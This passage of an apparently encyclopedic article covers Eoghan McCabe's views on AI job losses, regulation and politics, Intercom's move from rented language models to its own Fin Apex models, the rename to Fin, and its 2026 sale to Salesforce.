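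Klarna shows why contractors matter. In 2024 it said AI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The host of The Cognitive Revolution recalled that those agents worked for an outside firm. McCabe said he didn't believe the claim, because he hadn't seen any other company do the same, and he thought Klarna had since backtracked. But by February 2026 Klarna was claiming the equivalent of 800 agents, and its own workforce had fallen from more than 7,000 in 2022 to under 3,000, according to Fortune (2026). The fall covers all kinds of jobs, so AI in customer service can explain only part of it.

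Salesforce is a second possible example. Fini, which sells a competing support agent, says Salesforce cut 4,000 roles without lowering customer satisfaction. This is weak evidence on its own, because Fini has an interest in presenting the cuts as a success for AI. Clara Shih, who has led AI work at Salesforce and Meta, told Platformer that she expects AI to directly displace customer service workers. She doesn't think every job will go, but she thinks enough will that customer service stops being a good career to enter.

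McCabe's claim about his customers is plausible for 2025, but he cited no survey as evidence, and the claim doesn't show that customer support work is safe. By 2026 his company was more guarded. Fin's *What if it all goes right?*, an essay based on interviews with his co-founder Des Traynor, makes an optimistic case for AI but predicts "real dislocation" in the near term.

### Unrest and work kept for people

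McCabe expects AI to take over repetitive work first, and he doesn't regret its loss. He asked Kisin whether anyone really finds purpose in fitting the same small screw into an iPhone 500 times a day. Kisin replied that the purpose comes from feeding a family, and that a government cheque can't replace it. McCabe agreed, and said people also need to feel useful to others.

McCabe worried that if many young people had no work, they might turn to socialism or demand other drastic changes, and he mentioned the French Revolution. Kisin said that if half the population lost its jobs over 20 years while a handful of people collected the new wealth, almost everyone would favour redistribution. "I think that's right," McCabe said, but he doubted things would get that bad and thought society had a decade to discuss it. He pointed to the world's recovery from Covid and proposed no policy of his own.

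He expects people to reserve some jobs for humans, by law or by preference. His examples included judges and teachers, who do what a friend of his calls "socio-political work". He also thought audiences would still want human dancers, and that executives might pay for a human driver they could trust not to record them. In medicine he imagined AI making the diagnosis while a doctor persuaded the patient to follow the treatment. He advised young people to go into creative work or science, or to become expert at using AI.

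He recommends creative work partly for economic reasons. He told Rachitsky that the abundance of AI would "make automated things worth zero", which would leave human work scarce and valuable. If he is right, competition should eventually push down the $0.99 price that his own company charges for an automated answer.

### China, regulation and superintelligence

McCabe repeatedly told Triggernometry that AI was inevitable. He sees technology as discovery as much as invention, and suggested that several cultures had probably come up with the chair independently. That is a reasonable argument that someone would have built AI sooner or later. It doesn't settle how fast to build it or what precautions to take, so his case against slowing down depends mostly on China.

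He argued that if the West held back, China would continue and grow stronger economically and militarily. He said he was no expert on China, but he pointed to its nuclear power stations, its supply of batteries, motors and rare earths, and its free AI models, which came close to American ones. He had also heard that the United States had ten times as many data centres as China. If so, America could perhaps have delayed somewhat without losing its lead. He didn't discuss whether both countries might agree to slow down. He repeated a friend's remark that the technology industry, through its influence in Washington, could bring on an AI war with China just by talking about one, and he seemed to think this was happening.

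McCabe opposed regulation "as a rule" because he thought governments write rules badly, keep them too long and serve vested interests. But he said there was probably a line to draw at AI that teaches people to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Otherwise, he wanted the people building AI to be honest about its dangers. He said some companies cared less than others and had already done a lot of damage with social media, but he wouldn't name them.

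McCabe thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) sounded like "sci-fi stuff", and he objected to Kisin calling it a digital God. He could imagine AI becoming smarter than people and then rapidly improving itself, but he didn't think this would happen within ten years. He then considered 20 years, decided that might be too long an estimate, and said that nobody knew.

McCabe thought it "totally fair" to criticise AI's creators for having no idea what they are creating, but he also said that the risks were small. If the creators don't understand what they are making, it is hard to see how he could know that. In the same interview he described a risk that isn't small, swarms of drones that each run their own AI and pick their own targets, and said he didn't think anyone could defend against them. Although he calls himself a realist, he relies heavily on the idea that AI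 is coming anyway, which would be a reason to prepare for the dangers even if it were no reason to stop.

### Political positions

McCabe told Triggernometry that he belongs to the "tech right", the group of technology executives who moved towards Donald Trump around 2024. On his blog, which he last updated that year, he describes himself as a centrist with no political affiliation, according to the Irish Examiner. The newspaper found that in 2024 he gave $200,000 to campaigns supporting Trump's re-election and a smaller sum to a campaign for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In 2025 he made smaller donations to two Republican politicians.

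He has written often about Ireland, where he no longer lives. In July 2025 he posted on X that its "unfettered immigration policy" was destroying the country. In another post he predicted a year of violence on Irish streets and blamed those who had "imported people who do not share our values". He has also written that the West has moved too far towards collectivist values.

His politics affect his fears about AI. He worries that unemployed young people might choose socialism, and that a future president such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, might ban AI to protect workers. He also thinks language models have absorbed left-wing assumptions from Wikipedia, Reddit and the mainstream press. He doesn't believe a neutral model is possible and expects people to choose the values of their AI assistants, with parents choosing for their children. But he also worries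 that an assistant that shares its user's beliefs could entrench them more deeply than social media has.

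## New name, sale to Salesforce and present role, 2026

For the Fin agent's first three years, Intercom used other companies' language models to write its answers. It used versions of OpenAI's GPT until October 2024, when it switched to Anthropic's Claude. Traynor told Fortune (2024) that Intercom had compared millions of answers and chosen the model with the highest resolution rate. The average rate after the switch was 51%.

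McCabe was at first content to rent AI models from other companies, because he expected competitors to set themselves apart with the software they built around the models. In Fin's March 2026 post *The age of vertical models is here*, he admitted that he had changed his mind, writing that if every competitor uses the same general model, "you have no durable differentiation".

### From rented models to its own

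Developers usually make a language model in two stages. In pre-training, which is very expensive, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, a developer trains the model further for a particular job, either by showing it good examples or by rewarding its successful attempts. Intercom skipped pre-training by starting from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

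It began with small jobs, such as working out what a customer wants. Fin needs a clear statement of this before it can search a client's help pages, and customers often don't give one. A shopper might write "Hi", then "I have a question", then "the boots don't fit and I threw out the box". A model has to turn this into something like "Can I return boots without the box?" and detect when the shopper hasn't asked anything yet.

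GPT-4.1 used to do this. It cost roughly $250,000 a month, though Reid told Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, that he didn't remember the exact figure. According to the Fin website, Intercom split the job between two models. One decides whether the customer has raised an issue, and the other summarises it. For the summaries, Intercom post-trained a version of Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

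In tests published by Fin, the agent answered 63.4% of queries when it used Qwen's summaries and 63.3% when it used GPT-4.1's. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it answered only 55%. Intercom also trained a 14-billion-parameter version solely on conversations in which the customer had confirmed that the answer helped. With that version, the answer rate fell to 36.4% because the model learned to write nothing unless the issue was extremely clear.

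Reid said the successful version saved almost all of the money. The company's current website lists a 12.5% cost reduction, perhaps because the company measures the saving against a larger bill. Intercom was using five custom models before it replaced the main one.

### Apex and Operator

Intercom announced that replacement, Fin Apex 1.0, in March 2026. The company started with an open-weight model that had hundreds of billions of parameters and post-trained it on years of its own customer-service data, rewarding answers that had solved real customers' problems. Intercom wouldn't name the open-weight model, for competitive reasons and because it planned to switch base models over time.

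McCabe told VentureBeat that pre-training was "kind of a commodity now" and that post-training was the hard part, because it needs private data. VentureBeat objected that if the base model is so easy to replace, Intercom has little reason to keep secret which one it uses. The objection is fair, though naming the model would save a rival some testing.

Intercom ran the comparison with other models itself and measured the share of queries each one resolved:

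| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Out of 10,000 queries, Apex would resolve 200 more than either runner-up, leaving 2,690 for employees instead of 2,890. At $0.99 each, the extra resolutions would bring Intercom only $198. Apex's lower running cost probably matters more to Intercom's profits, since the company put it at about a fifth of the cost of using the leading general models. Apex also answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, and hallucinated 65% less than Sonnet 4.6.

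McCabe's most striking example was a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. But before Apex, Fin had been running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, so the gain doesn't show how far Apex leads the best models then available from other companies.

A higher resolution rate could also mean more customers are giving up without saying so. Reid told Bronsdon that Intercom guards against this by checking that the ratio of unconfirmed to confirmed resolutions stays roughly constant when it changes models. He also said that slower answers can raise the resolution rate, perhaps because customers think the bot has worked harder. Apex was the fastest model in the comparison, so this effect can't explain its lead.

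McCabe concluded from Apex that cheaper specialised models will take markets such as customer service from the big AI laboratories unless the laboratories build specialised models too. He argued that general models are cleverer than customer service requires. He thought Intercom had at least a year's lead over rivals such as Decagon and Sierra. Within weeks, the company opened Apex to outside developers and offered to license it to those two rivals.

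His company still needed general models for other work. In May it launched Operator, an internal agent for the employees who manage Fin. Operator analyses results, drafts help articles and works out why a conversation went wrong. An employee must approve each change it proposes. Product executive Brian Donohue told VentureBeat that Operator runs on Claude because its work is closer to software engineering. The company charges for Operator by usage, since there are no resolved queries to count.

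The Fin website now offers Apex 2.0, which produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first version. A related model for queries that take several steps produced 15% more than Claude Sonnet 5 in the company's tests, so it has so far kept its advantage over at least one newer general model.

### The change of name

McCabe (2026) announced on 12 May that Intercom was becoming Fin. Fisher (2026) reported in *Intercom Rebrands to Fin as AI Agent Becomes the Core Business* that the change took effect immediately. The company was still called Intercom when it launched Apex in March, so accounts that date the renaming to that month are wrong. Intercom remains the name of the help-desk software, which the company had just rebuilt as Intercom 2.

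McCabe thought the old name had become a burden. He wrote on the Fin blog that people rarely revise their idea of something familiar, which was why the company had played down or omitted the Intercom name when promoting its agent since 2023. He believed Fin had "provably superior technology", so he attributed the relative success of newer rivals to their having "no baggage". This explanation is convenient for him, as some clients may have preferred the rivals' products. He admitted that the name change was overdue.

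Some observers took the new name as preparation for a stock-market listing, according to VentureBeat. A month later McCabe agreed to sell the company instead.

### The sale to Salesforce

Salesforce (2026) announced on 15 June that it would buy Fin, the company, for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce is best known for software that businesses use to track their customers and sales. It expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year (November 2026 to January 2027). In its results of 26 August it brought the expected date forward to the third quarter, and it completed the deal on 10 September. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the investor Bessemer Venture Partners, also gave the final price as $3.6 billion.

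That is about 2.8 times Intercom's 2018 valuation of $1.275 billion, or growth of roughly 13% a year. If the company issued new shares in the meantime, each older share gained less.

The price is also about nine times the company's ARR, which had passed $400 million. In 2018 investors paid about 25 times contracted revenue. But the multiple of nine is an average across an older software business and a fast-growing AI agent. If Salesforce valued the older business at three times its ARR of about $300 million, the remaining $2.7 billion would be 27 times the agent's $100 million.

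McCabe said he was selling to reach more customers. In the announcement, he said Salesforce could spread Fin's technology "at a rate far faster than we could have ever achieved on our own". In his own post, *Salesforce signs definitive agreement to acquire Fin* (Intercom, 2026), he also praised Marc Benioff for still making big bets after 27 years as Salesforce's chief executive. In October 2025, he had said that Salesforce's hold on its customers gave it time to catch up in AI. Competition may also have influenced him. He had called the market "ruthlessly competitive" in March, and investors had put more than $1 billion into rivals such as Decagon and Sierra.

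The Irish Times' *Salesforce hopes Fin deal can paper over its AI cracks* (2026) was more sceptical. It said the reason for the purchase was clear, but that the deal also suggested Salesforce had not lived up to its own hype. Salesforce already sold AI agents under the name Agentforce, so it was paying $3.6 billion for something it had been trying to build itself.

Agentforce's annual recurring revenue reached $1.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026, up 205% in a year and about 12 times that of the Fin agent. It passed $1.5 billion the next quarter, but Salesforce also began counting additional products in that quarter, including the assistant Slackbot.

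Sales figures don't show how well the agents work, however. Salesforce said Fin would particularly suit smaller businesses that need to start quickly, and described Agentforce as "deeply customizable", which suggests that Agentforce was too much work to set up for some of them. Constellation Research's *Salesforce Acquires Fin and Leaves Us Reading Between the Agentic Lines* sets out an optimistic view of the deal, but even in that view Benioff is not content with what Agentforce can resolve. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about the quality of Salesforce's agents than about demand for them.

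### What Salesforce bought

The agent and the company now share a name, so their figures are easy to confuse:

| | Fin, the agent | Fin, the whole company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR, May 2026 | over $100 million | about $400 million | VentureBeat |
| Customers, May and June 2026 | 8,000 | over 30,000 | VentureBeat, Salesforce |
| Growth | 3.5 times, presumably in a year | 37% expected for 2026 | VentureBeat |

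The agent probably reached $100 million of ARR in April or May. McCabe wrote in March that it had "nearly" done so. Compare the Cloud's *Intercom builds Fin beyond customer service* then reported that it had passed $100 million, as did VentureBeat on 14 May. In June, Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, still described it as "approaching" $100 million, probably because it was using an older figure.

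Two million resolutions a week at $0.99 each come to about $103 million a year, which supports the higher figure. In August 2025, McCabe correctly predicted that the agent would reach that level by about May 2026. In March, the company expected half of its revenue to come from the agent by early 2027.

Salesforce's revenue forecast is roughly consistent with Fin's total of $400 million a year. In August, Salesforce added $200 million to its expected revenue for the fiscal year to cover Fin and Contentful, another company it was buying. It didn't say how much it expected from each, but at $400 million a year, Fin would bring in about $155 million between 10 September and the end of January.

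The 30,000 customers include businesses that use only the help desk. About 8,000 used the agent, among them Anthropic and the delivery company DoorDash. Intercom had already claimed more than 30,000 customers in June 2020, so the total seems to have barely changed in six years. Revenue grew because the average customer paid more, about $13,000 a year in 2026 compared with roughly $5,000 in 2020.

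The agent's resolution rate is less certain. When the sale closed, Salesforce gave the average as 76%, a figure that comes from Fin. In March the average was 67%. Apex may explain some of the increase, but the 76% could also be an average across selected clients, because Salesforce's June announcement had referred to "examples" of agents that resolved 76% of support volume on average.

### McCabe's role after the sale

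McCabe is chief executive of Fin, which is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs. When he announced the sale in June, he told customers that "little will practically change" and that Traynor would continue to run research and development. Salesforce Ben reported at the time that it was unclear what would happen to the company's roughly 1,400 employees.

McCabe has less freedom since the sale. He now works for a listed company, and he once argued that such a company could not have turned to AI as quickly as Intercom did. The Irish Examiner noted that he describes himself as someone who hated being told what to do, and wondered how he would adjust to running a company that is no longer his. Salesforce has said that Fin will keep developing its own models and serving its existing customers, and that the agent works with whatever help desk a business already uses.
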